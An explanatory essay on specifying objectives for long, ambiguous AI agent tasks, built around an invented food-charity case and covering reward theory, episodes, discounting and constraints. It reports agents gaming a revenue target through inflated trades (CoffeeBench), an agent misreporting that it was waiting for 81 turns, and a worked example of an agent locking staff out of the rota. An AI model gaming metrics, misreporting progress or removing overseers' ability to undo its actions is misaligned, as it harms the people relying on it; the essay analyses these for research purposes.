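# Specifying objectives for long-horizon AI tasks with ambiguous goals and deep human involvement

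## What makes a task long, ambiguous and dependent on people?

An AI system's objective is the statement people give it of what it should achieve, such as an instruction, a formula or a score on a test. The intended goal is what the people involved want from the work. The two can differ because people did not, or could not, write out the intended goal in full. An objective is well specified if a system that pursues it also serves the intended goal.

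For much of AI's history, researchers worked on problems where the objective nearly matched the intended goal, such as games, puzzles and programs that must pass a check. People now also give other kinds of work to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use tools such as a browser or a database and act over many steps without a new instruction for each. Some of this work takes weeks, starts from a request consistent with several goals, and cannot proceed without people to explain, correct and judge.

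### The standard recipe

The usual way to state an objective comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its basic model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. An episode is a run with a defined start and end, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

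Suppose a delivery robot has three moves to bring a parcel from a depot to a customer. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per move. The road takes three moves and always works, so its return is 10 − 3 = 7. The path through the park takes two moves, but on one day in five the gate is locked, and the robot turns back, uses up its three moves and delivers nothing. The park's expected return is 0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (−3) = 5.8, so the road is the better policy. If the robot instead loses 3 points per move, the road returns 10 − 9 = 1 and the park 0.8 × (10 − 6) + 0.2 × (−9) = 1.4, so the park is better. The better route changes only because the designer's view of how much a move matters has changed, and the robot has access to that view only through the penalty.

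The recipe has three parts: a complete statement of the task, an episode, and a score. For agents built on language models, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides the task statement into four items: a test of the outcome, a list of conditions that must hold throughout, the set of actions the agent may take, and a budget. An agent completes the task if the final state passes the test, but it completes the task properly only if it also took only allowed actions and the conditions held throughout.

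Chess fits this recipe almost perfectly. The rules define the task completely, each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and the board can be reset for the next one. A program can play millions of games and learn from each without anybody watching. Fixing code that fails a unit test fits nearly as well. A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the expected result, so it both specifies the agent's task and scores it. The run ends when the test passes, and the agent can always try again from a copy of the original code. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "crisp" for tasks on which anyone can verify success and experts reliably agree about the right answer.

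### A food charity asks for help

Here is an invented case of the other kind. A food charity asks an agent to "improve how we handle volunteers". The agent has twelve weeks and works every day with three members of staff: the director, who made the request; the coordinator, who recruits volunteers and draws up the rota; and the warehouse supervisor, who works beside the volunteers on their shifts. The agent can read the rota, draft messages, change the sign-up form and propose new shift patterns. The request could stand for at least four intended goals:

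- more sign-ups, because the charity is short of hands;
- better retention, because people come twice and then disappear;
- less staff time, because the coordinator spends most of the week on the phone filling gaps;
- fairer shifts, because the same few people always get the early start and the heavy lifting.

An agent can serve one of these at the expense of another. A recruitment drive brings sign-ups but also gives the coordinator hours of extra induction work. Automatic reminders save the coordinator time, but any volunteers who kept coming because somebody rang them may stop.

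The charity's task is long, ambiguous and dependent on people, but a task can have one of these properties without the others. Finding a bug in a large program can take days, even when it is clear what counts as finished. "Write the summary" is a short task, but it is ambiguous if it could refer to any of several documents. Taking dictation is short and clear, but it can't be done without the person dictating.

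### Length

Counting steps is a poor way to tell whether a task is long. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes to the world outside itself, both of them mistakes. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply.

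The number of steps a task requires can differ from the number an agent takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many clicks a particular agent takes.

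A large intrinsic horizon matters because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no later step repairs an earlier error, a chain of eight dependent steps succeeds about 92% of the time, and a chain of 100 about 37%. The number of steps at which agents fail also depends on the kind of work. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that a robot may fail abruptly at a handful of consecutive steps, while web agents cope with a similar number.

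The intrinsic horizon presupposes a known end state, since an optimal policy is optimal for something. Nobody can say how few actions it takes to improve the charity's handling of volunteers until somebody has said what would count as improved. Wang, Wen and colleagues offer a definition that is more useful here because it doesn't need an end state. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. The charity's task is long in this sense because the coordinator mentions in week two that the student volunteers have exams in May, and the rota the agent drafts in week nine will be wrong if that remark has been lost. The task's twelve-week duration doesn't make it long in this sense, because much of that time is waiting.

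Lost or mistaken information of this sort does its damage late. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin of the error at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the figures describe how such runs go wrong but don't measure how often.

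Task length is also commonly measured by how long the work takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports progress on work that is hard to score.

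The figure measures how demanding a task is by how long it takes a person, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The people whose times set the scale were skilled but new to the work, more like a freelancer just starting than someone who knows the organisation. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with criteria that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore not evidence that an agent could take over three days of the coordinator's job.

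### Ambiguity

A goal is underspecified when its statement fits several different intended goals, as the charity's request does. People in quite different positions could use the same five words, and the agent would be missing something different in each case.

The director may have retention in mind but not have said so. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, calls such a detail underexpressed, meaning that the goal is complete but not fully stated. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between users and agents, gives the example of a shopper for running shoes who does not mention a size until the agent asks. Deadlines, thresholds and recipients can be left out in the same way, according to the classification in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark built by removing information from long tasks.

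The goal may also be one that nobody has settled yet. Ram and colleagues call such a goal indeterminate. The person would accept some alternatives and reject others, so they are not indifferent, but they form these preferences only when they see the alternatives. In *AcCoRD*, the shopper first hears of carbon-fibre plates when the agent mentions a shoe that has one, and then wants it. At the charity, the coordinator might look at two draft rotas and immediately dislike one for a reason that no earlier interview would have brought up.

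There is some evidence that people often start in this state. In the formative study for *DuetUI* (2025), a system in which a user and an agent build an interface together, all twelve participants stated their goals in phases, beginning from what one called a "basic motivation", though this was a small group doing a particular activity. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites broader research by Bond and colleagues (2008), in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important, including in strategic decisions for organisations. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a method for training assistants to help with such goals, models the user as someone with a general direction that becomes concrete only when the assistant brings up a relevant option. It also assumes that users keep a goal once they have discovered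 it. That may be close enough for an afternoon of writing, but over twelve weeks the staff will probably change their minds about some of what they said.

Disagreement is a separate difficulty, because a request can be ambiguous even when each person's goal is settled and clearly stated. Suppose the director wants sign-ups to show to a funder, the coordinator wants fewer hours on the phone, and the supervisor wants the heavy shifts shared out. The agent could ask each of them and get three clear answers, and the request would still be just as ambiguous. Molinaro and colleagues propose that teams keep an explicit, shared record of goals, partly so that colleagues can see where their aims differ. They cite research on meetings in which different understandings of the purpose created tension over how to prepare and take part. Such a record would make the charity's disagreement visible, but someone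 with the authority to resolve it would still have to do so.

An agent that sees only the request cannot tell these situations apart, and mistaking one for another causes problems. A direct question works well when a director knows the answer, but a coordinator who has not formed a view may respond with a guess, which the agent then treats as a decision for ten weeks. The systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed almost never distinguished a tentative preference from a firm commitment. Some gaps are harmless, though. Ram and colleagues reserve the term "underconstrained" for details on which any reasonable choice will do, such as the layout of a reminder email, and an agent that stopped to settle all of them would get very little done.

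Ambiguity is also distinct from what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzziness. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether a result is good. Once the staff choose "more sign-ups" as their goal, it is no longer ambiguous and anyone can count the result, but "fairer shifts" stays fuzzy even after everybody agrees to it, because sensible people can still disagree about whether a rota is fair. Some fuzzy questions are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. For Bowkis and colleagues, the troublesome ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so collecting more opinions does not help.

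### People

People are part of the charity's task from beginning to end. A chess program, by contrast, may play against a person but needs nobody to explain the game along the way or judge whether the king is in checkmate. In the charity's task, people have four roles. First, they are the source of the goal, which exists only in the heads of the staff, if it exists at all. Second, they are co-workers who have information the agent lacks and carry out steps it cannot, such as greeting a nervous newcomer at the warehouse door. Third, they are judges, because there is no pass-or-fail test at the end of week twelve and someone has to say whether things are better. Fourth, they are affected by the result, whether or not they ever talk to the agent.

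The balance between these roles can shift as agents take on more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues sketch such a shift for AI safety research. At an early stage, people set the targets and do most of the difficult judging themselves. Later, the agents propose the directions, and people act more like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. The charity could see a similar shift within twelve weeks, with staff explaining a great deal in the first fortnight and mostly approving drafts by the last.

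Who supplies the goal also affects whether the co-workers act on it. In a 2026 study reported by Molinaro and colleagues, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had generated, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. So if an agent at the charity worked out an excellent target by itself, the coordinator might never act on it.

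One person can hold several roles, and their interests in those roles can conflict. The coordinator is a source of the goal, a daily co-worker and one of the judges, and could also lose paid hours if the goal is "less staff time". If the coordinator judges a working scheduling tool unfavourably, that could reflect their opinion of the tool or a reasonable fear for their job. All four possible goals concern the volunteers, but they did not make the request and are not among the three people the agent talks to every day.

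## Can the goal be written as a reward over an episode?

To train an agent on the charity's request in the standard way, somebody has to turn "improve how we handle volunteers" into a reward function. There may be no reward function that expresses what the staff want, or there may be one that nobody knows how to identify. Most of the theory is about whether such a function exists, but the charity would probably have more trouble finding it.

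### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis" in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives as it acts. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the goals for which this is true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also have to cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the most recent step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function fits the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

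- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Liking both equally is a valid answer, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
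- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on that step and not on the histories.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. On their own they already guarantee a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. With it, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

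u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount factor, the weight on everything that comes afterwards.

So the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms and fails for the rest. At the charity, completeness is in doubt because a coordinator who forms preferences only on seeing two draft rotas has no preferences about rotas nobody has drafted. Transitivity can fail for the staff as a group even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose the director ranks sign-ups first, then staff time, then fairness. The coordinator ranks staff time first, then fairness, then sign-ups, and the supervisor ranks fairness first, then sign-ups, then staff time. By two votes to one, sign-ups beat staff time, staff time beats fairness, and fairness beats sign-ups, and no reward function can represent that cycle.

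Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people are often irrational. They reply that how people behave while pursuing a goal is separate from what the goal is, and that their theorem assumes goals that can be stated rationally. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the charity still has to produce such a statement.

### A fair rota that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward function. It considers a designer who has in mind a set of acceptable policies for a learning agent. A reward function expresses the designer's task if all the acceptable policies share the highest expected return and every other policy gets less.

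The smallest relevant example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. A fair rota has this structure. Suppose the morning and afternoon shifts both involve heavy lifting, and the agent assigns each shift to either Amina or Ben. It can assign Amina then Ben, or Ben then Amina, but it can't give both shifts to the same person.

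A Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each person on each shift. Suppose assigning Amina earns 3 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon, and assigning Ben earns 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. The fair rotas then score 3 + 4 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the unfair ones score 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5, so each pair adds up to 10. The two pairs would have equal totals whatever the four numbers were, because each pair uses every number once. Both fair rotas therefore cannot beat both unfair ones, and if the fair rotas tie for first place, the unfair ones tie with them.

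The task breaks the fifth axiom because changing who lifted in the morning reverses the preference for the afternoon instead of scaling it. Ben is the better choice for the afternoon if Amina lifted in the morning, and the worse choice if he did.

A simple fix is to include who did the lifting in the morning in the description of the afternoon. A reward of 1 for choosing the other person then expresses the task exactly. Bowling and colleagues point to later work by Abel and others showing that adding information to the state resolves the example. For twelve weeks of rotas, though, somebody has to know in advance which facts will matter later. Recording everything doesn't solve this, because one two-way choice on each of 60 working days gives 2^60 possible histories, about a billion billion, and an agent can't learn a separate value for each.

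Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can infer little from random sets in tiny environments about how often this happens with tasks that people care about, but the results do show that the rota is not an isolated case. Rewards with several numbers per step can express more. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that they can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

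### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

In complicated environments, training often fails to find an acceptable policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. This is stricter than requiring it to separate acceptable policies from the rest. Abel and colleagues had also studied tasks stated as rankings of policies and proved that Markov rewards can't express some of them. A Markov reward can always make one particular policy come out best, provided that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But when the reward must rank all policies correctly, Skalse and Abate found that Markov rewards fail for most tasks of three kinds.

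Some goals with several objectives can't be written as a single Markov reward, because such a reward can combine the objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose the charity scores plans from 0 to 10 on retention and on fairness, and the director cares about whichever score is lower. One plan scores 4 on both, a second scores 10 on retention and 0 on fairness, and a third scores 0 on retention and 10 on fairness. The director wants the first plan, but with weights that add up to 1 its total is 4, while one of the other two always gets at least 5. Strict priorities ("fairness first, retention only to break ties") fail for the same underlying reason, and objectives with a hard limit on one quantity do too, except in trivial cases. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) extends this objection to biological goals that work as minimum requirements,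 which can violate independence.

A Markov reward also can't generally express caution about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a charity that needs five people on Saturday would sensibly choose the reliable 5. Economists usually model such caution with a curve that makes each extra unit worth a little less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories when the discount factor is at least 0.5, which it nearly always is in practice. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already secured, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account.

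The remaining kind, which they call modal, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The charity might want something similar, such as "make sure we can always go back to the old rota". In a single known environment, a reward for this exists, but it amounts to a list, compiled by hand, of the situations from which there is no way back. No single reward works across all environments, unless the modal condition has no real effect on the task.

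Reinforcement learning can still address these tasks, and Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for all three kinds. But the usual method of assigning one number to each step and adding them up fails.

### Who knows the right numbers?

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest separating a reward function's syntax from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. The syntax is the numbers, and the meaning is the ordering of policies they produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with quite different numbers can mean the same thing, as an active and a passive sentence can.

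It's also easy to write a reward that doesn't match what you meant. Abel and Ho imagine a runner training for a marathon who adds an intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless getting slower carries a matching penalty, the best strategy is to keep slowing down and speeding up again for ever. Adding a point for every volunteer who rejoins, with no penalty for those who leave, would be the same mistake.

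Abel and Ho describe Markov reward as one of many ways to express a goal. Average reward, strict priorities, constraints and satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) can all express preferences that Markov rewards can't. The first three tend to be harder to compute with, and nobody has established how hard satisficing is. Researchers have usually started from the reward, partly because it is convenient for planning. Abel and Ho raise the possibility of starting from the preferences instead, which at the charity would mean asking staff to compare possible results before anybody chooses a formula.

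The existence theorems assume those preferences are already known. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable reward or reports that there is none, but its inputs are a complete model of the environment and the set of acceptable policies. The charity has neither. It doesn't know how volunteers will respond to a new sign-up form, and if the staff could list the acceptable policies, they would hardly need the agent. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A reward that works in a town full of students might fail in one where most volunteers are retired, and the person writing it may not know which kind of town it is.

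Even the simplest formula, a weighted sum of the charity's four possible goals, needs three exchange rates, such as how many sign-ups are worth an hour of the coordinator's time, or how much unfairness is acceptable to keep one more volunteer. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to put a number on how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork. The rates can't be left vague, because different rates express different goals. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward that fits a given set of preferences is unique except for its scale.

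### What the end of an episode does

The length of the episode is also part of the objective. Suppose the agent can choose between two plans. Plan A is an intensive recruitment drive that adds 40 volunteers by week 12. The newcomers get a hurried induction, the regulars get tired of covering for them, and by week 30 the charity has lost 60 people, including 20 who were there before the agent arrived. Plan B adds 25 volunteers by week 12, and they stay.

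| How the plans are scored | Plan A | Plan B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in volunteers at week 12 | 40 | 25 | A |
| Change in volunteers at week 30 | −20 | 25 | B |
| Changes discounted by 0.90 per week | 8.8 | 7.1 | A |
| Changes discounted by 0.95 per week | 8.7 | 13.5 | B |

If the episode ends at week 12, the departures don't reduce the agent's reward, because they come after the last reward is given. The agent has chosen correctly for a score that ignores everything after week 12. Making the episode slightly longer may not help. If plan A loses people at a steady rate between weeks 12 and 30, it is still ahead at week 16, by about 27 to 25, and falls behind only during week 17. The agent is engaged for 12 weeks, but there is no reason to expect the effects of its work to end by then.

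The reset at the end of each training episode creates another problem, because an agent can try something disastrous and the damage never outlasts the episode. A chess program that loses its queen gets it back in the next game, and a simulated charity gets its volunteers back in the next run. At the real charity, a volunteer who leaves offended may never return. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployment, lists the ability to reset and ergodicity among the assumptions that rarely hold there. Ergodicity roughly means that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

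Discounting has the same effect as the cut-off, but milder. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, a reward in week 12 counts for 0.9^12, or 28%, of its full value, and one in week 30 for about 4%. If all the gains arrive in week 12 and all of plan A's losses in week 30, as in the table, the better plan changes at a discount factor of about 0.926. Probably no one at the charity has an opinion on whether the factor should be above or below that number.

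Engineers often choose the discount factor to make training stable or fast, but in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the preferences determine it, and it may differ from one step to another. Its effect also depends on how much time each step covers. With a factor of 0.99 and 100 steps a week, a loss in week 30 counts about 70 million times less than an equal gain in week 12.

Even if an episode is long enough to include the losses, the agent must still work out what caused them, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. The volunteers who leave in week 30 may be reacting to the hurried induction in week 5, to a new rota in week 20 or to something the agent had no part in. A longer delay means more actions that could have caused the losses, so a longer episode gives a more complete score but one that is harder to learn from.

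### Removing the end

One response is to remove the cut-off and treat the task as having no end. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes episodic tasks, which have a maximum number of steps, from continuing tasks, in which the agent and its environment interact without enforced termination. A continuing task can still use a discount, but the average reward avoids that arbitrary choice by giving every step equal weight. It is the expected total reward over the first n steps divided by n, as n grows without limit. If the charity's reward each week is the number of volunteers above or below the starting figure, and the numbers hold steady after week 30, plan A averages −20 and plan B averages 25.

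An infinite average gives no weight to any finite stretch of time, so a plan that causes a year of chaos before settling at 25 scores the same as plan B. Bowling and colleagues use a finer comparison, in which a policy is better if its running total is eventually ahead and stays ahead. That would count the bad year. But nobody at the charity can observe the infinite future under either rule, so at week 12 somebody still has to predict what will happen by week 30.

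Average reward also assumes a stable long run to average over, but the charity's exam periods, funding and staff all change. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that most research focused on episodic problems because continuing ones are hard, and that methods designed for episodes optimise the wrong thing when conditions change between episodes.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think the problem goes deeper than the episode. They reject four standard foundations for agents that keep learning: the MDP, the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards as the measure of success, and episodic benchmarks. They think these support one another, so replacing one at a time won't work. Whether or not their alternatives catch on, the charity has a more basic difficulty. Even a reward averaged over an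 endless future has to measure the right thing, and counting volunteers doesn't help if the staff wanted fairer shifts.

### A simulated year in business

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between episodic and continuing tasks to language-model agents. By its definition, most long benchmarks are episodic, since the agent receives a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the run ends once the goal is met. A continuing task has no such end point, and its score is an outcome that builds up over time.

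Their own example is a simulated online retail business. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and has 365 simulated days to run up to four shops, bargain with suppliers, set prices, ship orders and deal with returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Eighteen models each ran the full simulation five times.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with an average of ¥1,431,425, but it came sixteenth out of eighteen at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of those failed on day 17, before any revenue arrived, because the agents had to pay their costs immediately but waited at least nine days for the money from a sale.

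Experience did little to help the agents. When they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid more, relative to the best price they had already got, than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the team that built the benchmark. For 17 of the 18 models, a larger share of deals went to fraudulent suppliers late in the year than early on.

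One of the case histories illustrates credit assignment. In July, GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from a supplier that secretly sold defective stock. In August it checked the record, found that four had sold and none had been returned, praised the "clean return history" and ordered more at a higher price. But returns take three to seven days to come in, and the four phones were still within that period, so the agent had checked too soon. Ten days after the new order, half the units sold from that lot were coming back.

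The agent runs a continuing business, but its instructions state that only its final balance on day 365 counts. Unsold stock, the shops' reputation and good relations with suppliers are worth nothing at that point. The designers did close one loophole by settling returns still in transit before computing the final score.

Across all the runs, 115 orders lapsed in the last 14 days because they weren't shipped, compared with 46 in the first 14. This could be a rational response to the deadline. Under the instructions, the balance is the money in the bank and the platform wallet, and revenue reaches the wallet a few days after shipping, so an agent might conclude that late orders weren't worth the postage. It could equally be carelessness. The late lapses occurred in only 11 of the 90 runs, and growth in the closing weeks was flat rather than collapsing.

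For the charity, the benchmark is most useful as a test of task length alone. The objective is a sum of money and the instructions state that there is no real user, so the agents had a clear goal and nobody to consult. Most of them still failed to use a year of experience to make better decisions.

### The case for short episodes

Despite these drawbacks, a short episode has a safety advantage. An agent that gains nothing from the distant future has less reason to plan against the people overseeing it, because gaining influence, hiding a mistake or making itself hard to replace usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

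Suppose that in week 3 the charity's agent could move the rota into a system that only it can edit. The agent loses 5 points that week because of the disruption, then gains 1 point every week afterwards because the coordinator can no longer undo its changes. Over a thirty-week episode, the net gain is 27 − 5 = 22 points, and even over twelve weeks it is 9 − 5 = 4. If each week is a separate episode, the agent only loses the 5 points, so training would discourage the takeover even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

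The protection depends on keeping the episodes separate. If training rewards the agent for something it did one week that improves its score the next, the incentive comes back. The argument also covers only what this training rewards, and a language model might have picked up longer-range aims elsewhere.

The drawback is that an agent that ignores everything after Friday has no reason to resist a recruitment drive that will empty the warehouse by week 30. Someone else has to look that far ahead. In a training method called MONA, human overseers do this by approving or rejecting each step based on where they expect it to lead.

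## Do added constraints repair an incomplete objective?

If the charity's staff can't say how many shifts a complaint is worth, they may still be able to set a limit, such as "fill more shifts, but keep complaints from volunteers to at most five a week". People often add limits like this to repair an objective that leaves something out. Roy, Girgis and colleagues use constraints in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* because rewards alone often lead to behaviour nobody foresaw.

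### A limit in place of an exchange rate

A constrained MDP adds a second number to each step, the cost, and a limit d on its expected total. Leaving out the discounting that the usual version includes, as in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, and E stands for the expected value. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

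Suppose the reward is the number of extra shifts filled, the cost is the number of complaints, and the limit d is 60 complaints over twelve weeks, an average of 5 a week. Each week the agent can send polite reminders, which fill 6 extra shifts and draw 2 complaints, or insistent ones, which fill 10 and draw 8. The plan that earns the most reward within the limit is to be insistent for six weeks and polite for six, which causes exactly 60 complaints. The agent uses up the whole limit because switching a week from polite to insistent reminders fills more shifts.

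Algorithms often solve such problems by turning the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in units of reward, and the agent maximises

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

During training, the algorithm raises λ while the expected cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under the limit. In the example, a polite week is worth 6 − 2λ and an insistent one 10 − 8λ, which are equal when λ is 2/3. By choosing a limit of 60, the staff have implicitly accepted an exchange rate of two-thirds of a shift per complaint.

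The charity can't drop the limit and put that penalty into the reward instead. The agent would always be insistent if the penalty were below 2/3 and always polite if it were above. At exactly 2/3, every mixture of the two scores the same, including twelve insistent weeks in a row. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that this problem is general. The right penalty makes the right policy one of the best, but policies that break the limit may tie with it.

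Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity, two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis. The reminder example violates both. Insistent reminders every week break the limit, so polite ones are better. If a coin flip decides each week whether the agent sends its reminders or sends nothing, the insistent version averages 5 shifts and 4 complaints a week, and the polite version 3 shifts and 1 complaint. Both are now within the limit, so the insistent version is better, but independence requires the ranking to stay the same. Continuity requires some gamble between the half-and-half plan and twelve insistent weeks to be exactly as good as the polite plan. No such gamble exists, because the half-and-half plan is better than the polite plan, but adding any chance of twelve insistent weeks breaks the limit and makes it worse.

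The coin flip also reveals something odd about limits on averages, since insistent reminders became acceptable only because the agent might have sent nothing.

### Choosing the number

Somebody has to choose the limit d before the agent starts. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) notes that choosing it often takes much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. The charity has never counted complaints. If volunteers already make nine a week, a limit of five may be impossible to meet. If they make one, the agent can multiply complaints by five and still stay within the limit.

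Even checking whether any policy meets a set of limits can be difficult. Szepesvári shows that the problem is NP-hard for policies that never randomise, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Organisations often want such policies because it is hard to account for a decision made at random.

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, propose learning the limit instead, for cases such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws or the safe dose of a new drug. At each step, their agent observes the reward, the cost and a noisy sample of the limit. It averages recent samples and puts a margin of error around the average to get a range for the limit. The margin halves each time the number of observations quadruples. A pessimistic version of the agent plans for the strictest limit in the range, and an optimistic version plans for the most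 lenient.

The proven bounds on lost reward and total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on average violation per episode is about ten times smaller after 10,000 episodes than after 100. The charity has only one episode, and it has no source of threshold samples unless the agent asks the staff every week whether the complaints were tolerable. The method also learns only the threshold for a constraint that somebody has already listed.

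### Harms nobody listed

Harms that nobody listed don't count against a plan. Suppose the agent fills one more shift a week by giving the heavy lifting to the people least likely to object. Some of them strain their backs and say nothing, so the number of complaints stays the same. The agent prefers this plan because of the extra shift, however many people get hurt. A limit on injuries would deal with this case, but only if the staff had thought to add it. The next section covers a theorem about what optimisation does to attributes that an objective omits.

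An experiment in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) shows what agents can do in such a gap. Six language-model agents ran the farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents were simply maximising net income, the researchers saw no misconduct. They then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told them they would lose their role if they missed it. They also told the roasters that profit and costs were irrelevant, and added, "How you achieve the revenue target is fully your decision."

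When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they traded with each other at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could book $30,000 of revenue. When another model ran the second roaster, the two made inflated trades in all three runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro, two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused.

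The prompt prohibited nothing, so the agents were not disobeying it. When the researchers added one sentence that either banned such trades or warned that an auditor would review them, the trades disappeared in all three runs. The agents then tried to raise revenue by selling real coffee below cost. The first roaster's average net income fell from a profit of $187 to a loss of $3,896 with the ban and a loss of $2,065 with the warning, and its average revenue missed the target.

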